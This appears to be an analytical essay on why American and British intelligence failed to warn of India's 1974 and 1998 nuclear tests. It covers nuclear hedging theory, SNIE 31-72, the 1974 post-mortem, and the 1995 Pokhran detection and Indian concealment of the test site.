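# Intelligence warning failures when nuclear hedging states turned to weapons

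## Nuclear hedging and the task of warning that it has ended

Nuclear hedging is a policy of keeping the option to build nuclear weapons without openly building them. A hedging government builds reactors, trains physicists and engineers, and may stockpile the material needed for bombs, but it stops short of building an arsenal, sometimes for decades. Other governments want to know when that restraint ends, because sanctions and military strikes work best against a weapons programme in its early stages. Their intelligence services are responsible for warning them but have often failed to do so.

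Two of the best-known failures involved India, which exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and five more in May 1998. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, collected forty declassified American documents on the programme. They show that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was considering as early as 1958 whether India might choose to build nuclear weapons. Over the next forty years, American intelligence agencies built up a detailed picture of India's nuclear industry, but they did not warn of the 1974 or 1998 explosions.

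### Latency and hedging

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) write that Japan has had the means to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably make weapons within months. They find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans to do so.

A state is hedging when it deliberately keeps the ability to build nuclear weapons. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite (2002) placed hedging between pursuing the bomb and rolling back a bomb programme, and used it to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters feared in the 1960s never appeared. Levite and Dalton have since reserved "latency" for capability that builds up with no weapons plan behind it, and they use "threshold state" for one that could have a nuclear explosive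 device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. The wider sense of latency, which covers ability whatever the motive, is more useful for warning because outsiders can usually establish the ability long before they can establish the motive.

*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022) summarizes the scheme in political scientist Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, which sorts hedgers by what holds them back. A technical hedger faces no acute threat but keeps the technology available. An insurance hedger faces a threat but has a great power's guarantee, and would reconsider if the guarantee failed. Japan has let Washington know that it would do so. A hard hedger faces a threat without a protector, and lacks only domestic agreement that it should have the bomb. Governments that stop hedging either sprint for the weapon, if they are too strong for anyone to stop them,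 pursue it under the shelter of a great power that finds them useful, or pursue it in secret. The scheme suggests that the signs of hedging ending would be a rift with the United States for Japan and a shift in domestic politics for a hard hedger, neither of which would be visible at a reactor site.

Most countries that take an interest in the bomb never get it. MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* reports that at least 29 countries made some effort, 19 tried to develop a bomb and 10 succeeded. An intelligence service that had raised the alarm at every sign of interest would have been wrong about two times in three. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, thinks analysts did err in this direction by reading weapons intent into activity that had other motives. But Bollfrass, in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, compared American, British and West German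 assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s and found that a minority were clear overestimates, which were more likely where analysts expected an arms race. Both may be right, since Levite is generalising about every suspected aspirant and Bollfrass about two countries, one of which did build the bomb.

### What a reactor can and cannot show

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium, the material India used in 1974, comes from ordinary reactors. Most natural uranium is uranium-238. In a running reactor, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. A separation plant dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. The operator can then make it into reactor fuel or a bomb core. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium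 as enough for a first weapon.

India decided to develop the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium ore to separated plutonium, for cheap electricity and self-reliance. As NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* observes, that decision also gave it the technical means to make weapons. India did much of this work openly. In April 1964 its atomic energy department issued a press release about its new plutonium separation plant at Trombay, near Bombay, and the American consulate sent a copy to Washington. That November the CIA reported that India was building another plant, to turn plutonium into the metal that weapons require. India planned to open it in 1966 but could have it running by the autumn of 1965 if it chose.

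Facts of this kind helped analysts estimate how soon India could build a bomb, but evidence of whether it intended to came from elsewhere. In October 1964 the CIA's clandestine service reported that India could develop a bomb and that its government did not plan to. Ten years later, a few days after the first Indian test, West German intelligence put India's plutonium stock at perhaps 60 to 80 kilograms, which Bollfrass thinks was probably an underestimate. That is enough for seven to ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, but India did not decide to build an arsenal for another fifteen years.

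International law does not set a clear point at which hedging ends either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids its non-nuclear members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not define manufacture, so a member can go most of the way to a weapon without a breach, as Levite and Dalton point out. India never joined the treaty, so the ban does not bind it.

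American analysts therefore asked whether India could build a device and whether it would, two questions that Richelson finds throughout the documents up to 1974. They judged India's capability from its reactors, uranium, heavy water and possible delivery aircraft, and its intentions from the careers and opinions of its scientists and politicians, the pressures of party politics, and the threats from China and Pakistan. Bollfrass found that all three countries' services usually described current capabilities accurately but did much worse on intentions. More raw intelligence about intentions did not reliably help.

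### Four thresholds

"Going nuclear" can refer to any of four events: a leader's decision to build weapons, the completion of a working device, a test explosion, or a public declaration. These events may be years apart, and some states skip one or two of them.

A decision to build weapons, a device, a test and a declaration also leave very different traces. The decision may leave none outside a single office. A device can be stored in pieces in a vault. Levite and Dalton would count a state as arguably past the threshold once it has made the cores and components, even if it hasn't assembled them, because assembly takes only hours or days. A test shakes the ground, and preparing for one usually involves digging that satellites can photograph. A declaration is public, so it doesn't need to be detected.

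A nuclear test is a poor marker of when a state moves from hedging to building weapons, though outsiders are tempted to use it because, of these events, its date is the easiest to establish. South Africa was readying a test site in the Kalahari in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. It gave up the test under American and Soviet pressure but went on to build a handful of weapons. Brazil dug two test shafts but never built a weapon.

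India's case is even odder because the country tested a nuclear device long before it built nuclear weapons. Most of the dates in the table come from Bollfrass. The account of 1989 comes from Kampani's *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*, which draws on interviews with Indian officials and military officers.

| Date | Event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | India founds its Atomic Energy Commission under the physicist Homi Bhabha, with a covert interest in weapons | None |
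| 1964 | The Trombay plutonium plant opens; China tests its first bomb; Indian work on "peaceful" explosives starts and soon stops | None (growing latency) |
| 1972 | Scientists formally resume work on a device | Decision to build a device, though not an arsenal |
| 18 May 1974 | India explodes the device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert | Finished device and test |
| 1980 | India seems to commit itself to explosives that are not "peaceful" | A partial decision |
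| Spring 1989 | The prime minister authorises work on usable weapons | Decision to build an arsenal |
| About 1990, or 1994–95 | India becomes able to deliver a weapon | Usable weapon (date in dispute) |
| 11 and 13 May 1998 | India sets off five explosions and announces that it is a nuclear weapon state | Second round of tests, and declaration |

India's government called the 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", the kind that engineers then hoped to use for excavation. The device was physically like a bomb, but the label was not wholly misleading, because India made no effort during the rest of the 1970s to turn the device into something an aircraft could carry. Levite and Dalton therefore treat India as a threshold state that was still hedging until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

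### When India had usable weapons

Bollfrass dates India's ability to deliver nuclear weapons to around 1990. Kampani (2014), in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, argues that India could not deliver them reliably until 1994–95, and that political leaders did not make them militarily operational until 1999, the year after the tests.

Kampani's argument depends on the difference between a device, a weapon and a force. A device only has to explode, while a weapon must also be compact, rugged and compatible with the aircraft or missile that carries it. A force needs a chain of command, drills and plans. In a summary for the Atlantic Council, Kampani noted that the five established nuclear powers took up to two years to turn a test device into a weapon, while South Africa took eight, Pakistan ten and India fifteen.

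On this account, secrecy caused the Indian delay. Leaders feared that the United States would press them to give up the programme, so they confined knowledge of it to a few scientists and officials and excluded the armed forces. India had bought Mirage 2000 aircraft from France in the mid-1980s, but nobody asked the air force to assess them for nuclear missions or to master the computer code that controlled them. Rewriting the code of an older and simpler aircraft, the Jaguar, had taken about five years. When a crisis with Pakistan over Kashmir began in the winter of 1989–90, the air force had not yet seen the prototype weapon.

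Jayita Sarkar, in *Article Review* (South Asian Voices, 2014), objected that many of Kampani's interviewees are anonymous, which makes his claims very hard to check. She added that scarce money and foreign technology bans may have slowed India as much as secrecy did. Kampani (2014), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, replied that there is no archive to check the claims against. India has released almost no defence records from the late 1950s onward, and the officials in charge avoided paper or drew up plans in pencil and destroyed them after the meeting. Anit Mukherjee and George Perkovich, two other specialists on India, also rejected Kampani's thesis that secrecy was the cause of India's slow progress.

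Most of this dispute concerns why India was slow and does not challenge the dates, which are closer than they look. Bollfrass's footnote for the 1990 date cites Kampani's own article, and Sarkar, in *ISSF Article Review 28*, summarises Kampani as saying that India acquired weapons in 1989–90 but could not deliver them "reliably or safely" until 1994–95 or possibly 1996. India most likely had bombs of some kind by 1990 and could deliver them reliably by the middle of the decade.

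Kampani's evidence fits poorly with Narang's typology. MIT News lists India among the sprinters, the states too strong for others to stop. But a government that hid its arsenal even from its own air force, for fear of American pressure, looks more like a hider.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice, months or years ahead, that a state is likely to change course, while tactical warning is notice, days or weeks ahead, that it is preparing a particular act, such as a test.

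On any of the dates above, India had held nuclear weapons for years before its tests revealed them in May 1998, and four governments in turn had kept them secret. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), written for Congress that summer, notes that American specialists had understood since 1974 that India could set off a nuclear explosion at any time. In May 1998 they did not know that it was about to do so. The failure was thus chiefly one of tactical warning, though it also had a strategic side, because a newly elected government was taking India from a hidden arsenal to an open one.

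A bigger strategic miss may have come in 1989, when the prime minister gave the order. Kampani writes that in the following years American policymakers agreed that India could field a nuclear force and that only normative restraint held it back. Kampani's own findings suggest instead that India had decided to arm but could not yet deliver the weapons. If that is right, Washington overrated both India's capability and its restraint. The estimates that Bollfrass examined stop in the 1980s, so they cannot show how much American analysts knew about the 1989 decision.

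An intelligence service can do well at one kind of warning and badly at the other, and it can promise more than it can deliver. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which drafts the government's agreed assessments, judged that India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years unless it expected large-scale Chinese hostilities. The committee also promised ministers six months' notice of a test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale test underground. But it made an exception for an explosion meant only to demonstrate India's ability, which India could carry out at short notice and could probably prepare in secret for some time. The 1974 test arguably fell under that exception, and ministers did not get six months' notice.

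Tactical warning is useful only if someone can act on it. In late 1995 American agencies detected test preparations at Pokhran, Washington protested, and India held off testing, which many observers attributed to the protest. Best adds that foreknowledge in 1998 would not necessarily have let the United States prevent the explosions.

### Collecting evidence and turning it into a warning

There are three main kinds of secret collection. Satellites and aircraft take images, listening stations intercept communications, and human sources, from recruited agents to diplomats with good contacts, report what they see and hear. Newspapers, speeches and official publications, such as the press release on the Trombay plant, also provide a large amount of open information.

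Each kind of intelligence suits some thresholds better than others. Images show buildings, shafts and vehicles, so they are good for detecting test preparations. Intercepts can reveal plans before construction starts. An August 1972 report by the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, used them to describe Indian atomic projects, including a power station near Madras. But intercepts depend on people using radios and telephones, and the officials who ran India's weapons work in the 1990s preferred to talk in person. Human sources are therefore the best hope of learning about a decision. In 1990 India's nuclear chain of command consisted of three people: the prime minister, the prime minister's principal secretary and the defence minister's scientific adviser. An agent would have needed access to one of them or to someone they trusted.

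Warning starts with a choice of priorities, well before collection. Satellites, linguists and analysts are scarce, and India was never at the centre of American security concerns. Once a subject becomes a priority, analysts tell collectors what to look for. In June 1961 the interagency committee on foreign nuclear programmes sent such a request about India to posts in Europe as well as South Asia. In March 1966 the State Department asked its New Delhi embassy to report, among other things, any activity in remote areas that might suggest a test site. Such activity is an indicator, meaning an observable sign that is more likely if the feared act is being prepared than if it is not.

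Someone then has to examine the material collected, a step called exploitation. This step is easy to neglect, and the official review of the 1998 failure found that American agencies gathered far more imagery than they could examine. Analysts combine the useful results into a judgment. The most formal judgment is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint view of all the American intelligence agencies. A Special NIE (SNIE) addresses a single urgent question. An SNIE of October 1965 noted that India might present an underground test as peaceful, nearly nine years before India did so.

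A judgment becomes a warning when somebody decides that the evidence is strong enough to present to a president or minister. That decision can lead to a miss, when an event happens without a warning, or to a false alarm, when the predicted event doesn't happen. After a serious miss, the agencies usually hold a post-mortem, an official review of what went wrong. The American agencies held post-mortems in 1974 and 1998, and Richelson found the two reviews' explanations "strikingly similar".

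## Choosing what to watch: India's test of 1974

India's first nuclear explosion, on 18 May 1974, surprised the American government, although its officials had been reading reports of a coming test since late 1971. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) uses declassified cables and estimates to trace what became of those reports. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were occupied with Vietnam and relations with Moscow and Beijing. They cared little for the NPT and had leaned towards Pakistan in its 1971 war with India. Intelligence agencies tend to watch what their most senior readers ask about, and Nixon and Kissinger seldom asked about an Indian bomb.

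### Rumours of a test, early 1972

Around the start of 1972, secret sources told American intelligence that India was about to test a nuclear device. Some expected a test in January, some expected one at some point in 1972, and others reported only that the government was starting work on a "peaceful" explosion. On 6 January the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi for an assessment.

The department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) answered first. In a note of 14 January, its analysts wrote that India could produce 20 to 30 weapons and could easily test one underground, perhaps in an abandoned mine, where outsiders would struggle to find it. They added that the United States had given only modest priority to collecting the relevant intelligence, so a concerted Indian effort to conceal the preparations "may well succeed". Bollfrass points out in *Separating Isotope Facts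 from Fallacies* that American collectors had found no direct physical evidence of a test, but INR had explained why they might miss it.

The same note gave officials a reason to leave the priority unchanged. INR thought a test would mainly show off Indian science and have "negligible" strategic significance, because India was years away from a credible deterrent against China. An official deciding where to point satellites could have concluded that the United States might well miss an Indian test and that missing it would not matter much.

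The embassy replied a week later that a test in the coming weeks was unlikely. But it saw "straws" suggesting that India would test eventually, such as the government's public admission that it was studying how to test safely underground. In a longer assessment in February, INR's analysts wrote that India had quite possibly assembled one or more devices already, but that a decision to test was unlikely within months and might be several years off.

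In his history of the Indian programme, which the National Security Archive follows, George Perkovich conjectures that India's leaders supported a device in principle by late 1971, that scientists began building its main components in spring 1972, and that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved final preparations that September. If so, the secret sources were right about India's direction but wrong about the date. Analysts at the time could check only the date, and January passed without an explosion.

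### What the allies thought

Canada had supplied CIRUS, the research reactor at Trombay that made most of India's unsafeguarded plutonium, so Washington consulted Canadian officials, who disagreed with one another. James Lorne Gray, the head of Canada's atomic energy board, had just visited India and talked to Homi Sethna, the chairman of the Indian Atomic Energy Commission. Gray came away convinced that Sethna opposed a test, that there was "no chance" of one while Sethna and Gandhi held office, and that India would need three or four years to prepare. Other Canadian officials told the American science attaché in Ottawa that India would need a year at most. The attaché suspected that Sethna had misled Gray. Gray did correctly predict that Sethna would lead the project if India went ahead.

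The Canadians also had a more concrete clue, which was that India had stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production about eighteen months earlier. This worried Ottawa enough that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. Even so, the Canadian embassy in Washington said in March that it had no evidence that India had decided to go ahead, and it thought India could not do so without revealing some sign of its intentions. This was roughly the opposite of what INR had written in January. In April the British reported no evidence of a decision either.

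That month the Canadians asked to see the intelligence reports that had started the inquiry. The State Department refused, telling them only that the reports were numerous, consistent and apparently reliable enough to have forced a review. Canada, which knew Trombay best, therefore gave its opinion without seeing the evidence that had alarmed the Americans.

In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the State Department that his government believed India had decided to test, for prestige and as a warning to others, and could do so at any time. He said the site would be the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. This was very close to the truth. According to Perkovich, Indian scientists had started on the components only weeks before, and India did test in that desert. But cables from Tokyo and Geneva over the next few days raised doubts, and American officials discounted the report because it did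 not represent the official view of the Japanese foreign ministry. According to Arpi (2011), in *Mrs Gandhi's Triumph*, they also found it "scanty".

It was reasonable to doubt Murata's claim about the decision, since Murata gave motives for a test but no evidence of an order. But the Americans could check the claim about the desert themselves. The New Delhi embassy still had its 1966 request to watch remote areas, and satellites could photograph Rajasthan whether or not Tokyo endorsed its diplomat's claims.

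### "Roughly even": the estimate of August 1972

On 5 July 1972, in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972), Kissinger asked the departments to study what an Indian nuclear test would mean for American policy, how other countries would react and what positions the United States might take. The intelligence agencies contributed a Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 31-72, dated 3 August. Sisco attached its full text to a briefing for the deputy secretary of state, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972).

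The estimators judged that India had enough plutonium for 10 to 12 bombs and could make about two more each year, a lower figure than INR's. They wrote that India could explode a device anywhere from a few days to a year after deciding to. The range was wide because they did not know how much preliminary work Indian scientists had done. Only a few people would have to know, from the prime minister to the crew at the test site, so the decision and the test could surprise most Indians as well as the outside world. The estimators would not promise advance warning. They expected India to use a cave, a tunnel or a worked-out mine, because drilling a vertical hole would probably take more than a year.

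The estimators then set out the arguments for and against a test. A test would raise India's standing, overawe its neighbours and please voters. Most of the arguments against it concerned foreign reactions, and these were losing force. Debt repayments already took up more than half of the aid India received, so a threat to cut off aid was weaker than it looked. The estimators thought Gandhi would be choosing between "yes" and "not now" at any given moment, and that the odds were high that India would test eventually. They put the chances of a test within the next several years at "roughly even".

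Later accounts often blur this forecast. The National Security Archive describes it as a 50–50 chance that India had already decided to test, but the estimators were giving even odds of a test within several years. Officials worded it loosely from the start, and on 21 September David Schneider, the State Department's country director for India, told British diplomats that the odds were about even that India would make a decision. The difference mattered for intelligence work, because an even chance that India had already decided meant someone should have been searching for a test site that week, while an even chance of a test by the later 1970s was much easier to set aside.

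Earlier false alarms had also made analysts wary. The estimators listed three occasions when rumours of a test had proved false: the run-up to the March 1971 elections, Republic Day in January 1972 and the Simla conference that June. American estimators had also been wrong in October 1964, when, days after China's first nuclear test, they judged it more likely than not that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years.

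The estimate wrongly judged it unlikely that India would carry out a single "peaceful" explosion and then stop. Its reasoning was that peaceful explosions made little sense for India, and that a government that had accepted the diplomatic damage of a test would want some weapons in return. India did stop after one explosion, and made no usable weapons for the rest of the decade. The error looks like mirror-imaging, the assumption that another government weighs advantages and drawbacks as one's own would.

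### Twenty months of neglect

The departments finished their study on 1 September 1972 and sent it to Kissinger, but it sat on his desk. Perkovich estimates that Gandhi approved the final preparations that month. From October, American analysts wrote less and less about the Indian programme and did not return to it before the test.

Washington still received some evidence that India might test. John Pinajian, a scientist from the Oak Ridge laboratory, represented the US Atomic Energy Commission in India. He had Indian approval for an experiment at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Trombay, but its director, Raja Ramanna, kept turning him away. In April 1973 Pinajian told the American consul in Bombay, David Bane, that this and other signs suggested that India "may well have decided" to test. Bane reported this to Washington as a subjective and impressionistic view, but he agreed that the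 Indians probably did not want an American looking around.

A month later Pinajian did get into the centre, and he noticed that the people responsible for experimental work were missing. He was also getting help with his experiment from another Indian institute, which weighed against suspicion. Refusing a visitor is weak evidence on its own, since laboratory directors have many reasons to do it. But this director was one of the leaders of the bomb project, and the missing staff were a second sign from the same centre. The secretary of state, William Rogers, knew of the report and asked for more information, but the intelligence agencies did little with the report.

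In January 1974, four months before the explosion, the New Delhi embassy reported that an early test was less likely than in previous years. It gave India's worsening economy as the main reason, and noted that there were none of the rumours that had circulated in 1972. The officials who approved the cable included Russell Jack Smith, the CIA's station chief in New Delhi and a former head of analysis at the agency.

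Neither argument was strong. The embassy admitted in the same cable that it knew little about the debate inside the Indian government, so it had little basis for treating the lack of rumours as a good sign. It may also have lost an informant with a connection to the prime minister's secretariat, whom it had used in early 1972. The National Security Archive suggests that this informant may have been a man whom press leaks later exposed. Rumours also tend to spread while a government is debating a decision and to stop once a few people are carrying it out.

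The state of the economy was a poor indicator of whether India would test, because hard times could support either conclusion. In January they had been a reason for India not to test. On the day of the test in May, the embassy sent Washington an explanation signed by Schneider, by then its second-in-command, which suggested that Gandhi's government had needed to lift the gloom at home and wanted the world to take India seriously.

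### What the post-mortem found

Richelson records that on 24 May, six days after the explosion, Daniel Graham told the chiefs of the intelligence agencies that he had ordered a review. Graham coordinated the agencies on behalf of the director of central intelligence. The previous winter, the staff who carried out the review had examined the failure to foresee the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Their report on that war was the first of seven that an article by the CIA (1977) describes.

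The result was the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974). Censors have removed large parts of it, but its main criticisms are public.

The first was the low priority given to India. The reviewers found no sense of urgency about India anywhere in the intelligence agencies and thought this might reflect policymakers' attitudes. They traced the 20-month decline in reporting to the same cause, but conceded that India was a difficult target.

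They also found that several agencies could have produced hard evidence of what India intended, but each assumed that this was mainly the job of "the other guy". Analysts paid little attention to the few reports that did bear on Indian intentions, including Pinajian's, and collectors did not follow them up. Collectors have no reason to send a source out again if they hear nothing back from analysts.

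The third criticism was that the agencies had concentrated on India's capabilities at the expense of its intentions. This is fair as a criticism of the collection effort but a little harsh on SNIE 31-72, which devoted more pages to India's motives than to its reactors. Analysts lacked evidence from inside Gandhi's circle, so they reasoned about what a prime minister in her position would probably want. Getting better evidence would have required recruiting someone close to her or inside the nuclear establishment, and making that a higher priority would not have guaranteed success.

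The most avoidable mistake was failing to have satellite photographs examined. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) flew the satellites, and specialists at the National Photographic Interpretation Center examined the film when analysts asked them to. The reviewers found that analysts had requested specific photographs from the NRO but had not asked the center to examine them.

The National Security Archive infers that these were pictures of the Thar Desert. That is likely, but the censors cut the passage that would confirm it, and the public record does not show whether an interpreter would have seen anything suspicious. India buried the device about 109 metres down, according to an American analysis that Richelson published. If the estimators were right that a vertical hole would take more than a year to dig, there would have been many chances to photograph the work, but they had told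 their readers to expect a cave or a mine.

Of these faults, the failure to examine the photographs is the strongest evidence that the United States could have done better with what it already had. Foreign secrecy did not prevent analysts from examining them, and the expensive work of taking them was already done. The reviewers recommended fixing the system for requesting imagery and giving proliferation a much higher priority, but their advice had little effect.

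### Would 60–40 have made a difference?

The reviewers were especially critical of SNIE 31-72, which they thought "waffled". They argued that, given its own findings, the estimate should have put the odds at 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. The explosion does not settle whether they were right, because events with a 50 percent chance often happen. In practice, the higher figure would have mattered only if it had led someone in Washington to act differently.

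The difference in annual risk is small. If "several years" means five and the risk was the same in each, a 50 percent chance over the whole period is about 13 percent a year, and a 60 percent chance is about 17 percent. An official wondering whether to worry about India in 1973 would have learned little from the change.

American diplomacy did not depend on the odds either, because the obstacles it faced would have been just as large at 60 percent. Sisco wanted to concentrate on influencing India before a test, but he noted that most of the available steps were not new and that Washington had been taking many of them since the mid-1960s. Poor relations with India were a handicap, and the interagency study warned that a conspicuous American effort would probably speed up an Indian decision. The strongest source of leverage was the enriched uranium that the United States supplied for two power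 reactors at Tarapur, but India still owed about $88 million for the reactors and their fuel and could have refused to pay.

Washington also had little time. The estimators thought private approaches would work best well before India decided. If Gandhi gave final approval in September 1972, Washington had a few weeks after the estimate to make them. Protests can still work later, as one seems to have done in 1995, but they require evidence that a test is being prepared, which a revised percentage would not have provided.

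The case for action was strongest in intelligence collection, where a 50 percent chance was more than enough to justify acting. Asking interpreters to examine film the NRO had already shot would have been worth the effort even at much lower odds.

The reviewers still had a point about how people read such odds. A busy official can take "roughly even" to mean that the analysts do not know, but may respond to "more likely than not" by asking what to do next. However, the estimators had used "better than even" in 1964 and been wrong. They would have helped more by listing the signs they expected to see if India had given the order, including Rajasthan as one place to look, and by naming the office responsible for looking.

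### Britain, Canada and the promise about the reactor

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did no better, though it described the coming event more precisely. Early in 1969 it predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct but useless as a warning. Later in 1969 the committee promised six months' notice, except for a mere demonstration. This was little better, because the exception covered a "peaceful" underground test, the most likely first step for a government that publicly rejected nuclear weapons.

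In 1971 the British Foreign Office concluded that India had rejected making weapons but reserved the right to conduct peaceful explosions. In December 1973 the committee wrote that India might develop such explosives, and that they would show it could make a bomb. It expected India to decide to build actual weapons only in response to a Chinese threat of full-scale attack or practical steps by Pakistan. Bollfrass argues that this preoccupation with China helped keep Western analysts from noticing the preparations for the 1974 test, because they were waiting for a foreign threat to push India into acting. The committee had correctly identified the form of the test five months ahead but gave no date.

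Bollfrass's second explanation for the American and British failures is that analysts expected India to keep its agreements with its reactor suppliers. India made the plutonium for its device in the CIRUS reactor, with Canadian technology and American heavy water, after promising to use both only for peaceful purposes. It held that a peaceful explosion was a peaceful purpose. Analysts who took the promise at face value would have concluded that India had no unrestricted plutonium and could not test soon.

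In 1963 American analysts assumed that India would have to free itself from foreign controls before it could build a nuclear device. They estimated that this would take about two years and that building the device would take two or three more. By 1972 they had dropped that assumption. The United States had formally told the Indian Atomic Energy Commission in November 1970 that using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive would break the terms on which India had received the heavy water. In February 1972 INR predicted that India would claim otherwise. SNIE 31-72 treated CIRUS as the source of India's bomb material and noted that a written promise was the only safeguard on it. A State Department analysis of the agreements reached the same view that October, because inspectors were watching the American and Canadian power reactors but nobody was regularly inspecting CIRUS. Misplaced trust in the promise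 therefore does not explain why Washington missed the test.

It does not fully explain the British failure either. The 1969 passage that Bollfrass quotes is about India's first two power stations, where the committee expected safeguards to make diversion difficult if not impossible. India did not use those stations for its device. Canada had grounds for suspicion from 1968, when its inspectors visited CIRUS and found data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In another assessment, British analysts wrote that India might evade the safeguards on "the Canadian reactors", but they removed that judgment before passing the paper to their intelligence partners, including Canada.

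## Watching a test site that is being hidden: Pokhran, 1995 to 1998

The American protest that seems to have stopped an Indian test in late 1995 also showed India some of the signs that analysts were looking for. When India tested at Pokhran in May 1998, American officials learned of the explosions from seismic monitors, Gertz reported the next day in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*.

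### The detection of December 1995

The preparations began in November 1995. Satellites photographed workers clearing debris from a shaft 328 feet (100 metres) deep, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India Reignites Atomic Debate*. Burr (2013), of the National Security Archive, published thirteen declassified documents on the episode, including emails that American arms control officials circulated as new pictures came in.

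The emails show how hard the satellite pictures were to interpret. Analysts were watching at least two spots on the range and could see cables at one of them. This mattered because engineers lower cables into the hole with a nuclear device to measure the explosion. On 13 December the analysts noted that a thick cable had turned into two smaller ones joined together. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle, and the government's photo interpreters could not explain the change. One official called the evidence "clear as mud". At the other spot, Drill Site 3, there were trucks, people and what was probably a satellite television truck. An official joked that it was for watching MTV, but Burr mentions the possibility that the dish was for sending encrypted messages.

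Washington acted before anyone had explained the cables. On 10 December the State Department instructed its embassy in New Delhi to express "grave concerns" about a possible test, and asked Japan to object as well. A few days later the ambassador, Frank Wisner, met A.N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister P.V. Narasimha Rao. He showed Varma satellite photographs of the site and warned that a test would backfire on India because it would trigger sanctions under American law. Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey* retells the meeting from Vinay Sitapati's biography of Rao. In that version, Varma asked to keep the photographs so that Indian scientists could look at them, and Wisner refused.

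The State Department had wanted to keep the dispute private because officials feared that publicity would make it very hard for Rao to back down (Fair 2005, *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*). But on 15 December, the *New York Times* reported the suspected preparations. India's foreign minister denied them. President Clinton telephoned Rao, who, in Sitapati's account, replied that India was ready to explode a device but had no plan to do so at present. India did not go ahead with a test.

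The protest deserves the most credit if Rao had already decided to test. Live History India reports that the scientists had set the date for 19 December and lowered the bomb into its shaft, then had to take it out again when Rao postponed the test. But American officials at the time did not believe that Rao had decided. On 24 January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged a test unlikely, and its analyst Steven Ghitelman wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising them to test. Burr thinks Rao did just that. Robert Rochlin, a scientist at the American arms control agency, suggested in a draft paper that the United States lacked the leverage to reverse a firm decision. According to Gertz, the CIA told Congress in 1997 that India had probably put off a test to protect its foreign relations and attract investment. The protest most likely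 made an already reluctant Rao less willing to test.

Outsiders could confirm from commercial satellite images that there had been activity at the test site. Gupta and Pabian (1997), in *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert*, used such images to find the crater from the 1974 test and a military range next to it, near the village of Khetolai. In a second article, *Commercial Satellite Imagery and the CTBT Verification Process* (1998), they reported that between March 1995 and March 1996 brush fires had stripped a large area of vegetation, new security perimeters had gone up, and vehicles had left many more tracks around the old crater. An image from an Indian satellite showed the same changes, although Indian defence officials had flatly denied any nuclear activity at the site. The images could not show what the work was for, but Gupta and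 Pabian judged it consistent with testing unconventional weapons, including nuclear ones.

### What the protest gave away

David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who led the official review of the 1998 failure, discussed the effects of the 1995 protest at a press conference on 2 June 1998. According to the transcript hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (1998), he said that the United States had "probably averted a test in 95 and 96". But a government that learns what others are watching on its territory also learns what to hide, and he thought American intelligence "probably did suffer a little bit" as a result. He blamed press reports as well as the ambassador.

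His claim is weaker for 1996 than for 1995. In May 1996 Atal Bihari Vajpayee, leader of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), became prime minister for less than two weeks and ordered a test. American intelligence reportedly noticed more activity at Pokhran that spring, and Washington again urged India to hold off. Fair, following Perkovich, reports that the Indian team put at least one nuclear device into a shaft without the Americans detecting it. Vajpayee withdrew the order because his government was about to fall and its successor would have faced the consequences. American intelligence thus missed the most alarming step, and Indian politics explains the outcome at least as well as American pressure does.

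Indian engineers knew when to work from the published orbits of American spy satellites, which amateurs had been tracking for decades with little more than binoculars and stopwatches. India also had its own imaging satellites, with a resolution of 5.8 metres, which gave its scientists a sense of what was visible from space, as Krishnan and Jose (1998) reported in *Feint and jab*. Wisner's photographs showed India which changes on the ground had made the Americans suspicious, and therefore what its engineers needed to put back after working. According to Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, these changes were the movements of vehicles and test equipment.

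This is a general problem with using intelligence to stop something. A vague protest is easy to deny, and Clark writes that the Indians did ask why Washington expected a test, but a specific protest reveals the indicators behind it, which the target can hide next time. Jeremiah still defended the choice, arguing that intelligence has no value unless it is used. He thought the agencies should have assumed after 1995 that India knew some of their indicators, and should have looked for others. He also pointed out that a government need not reveal everything it knows.

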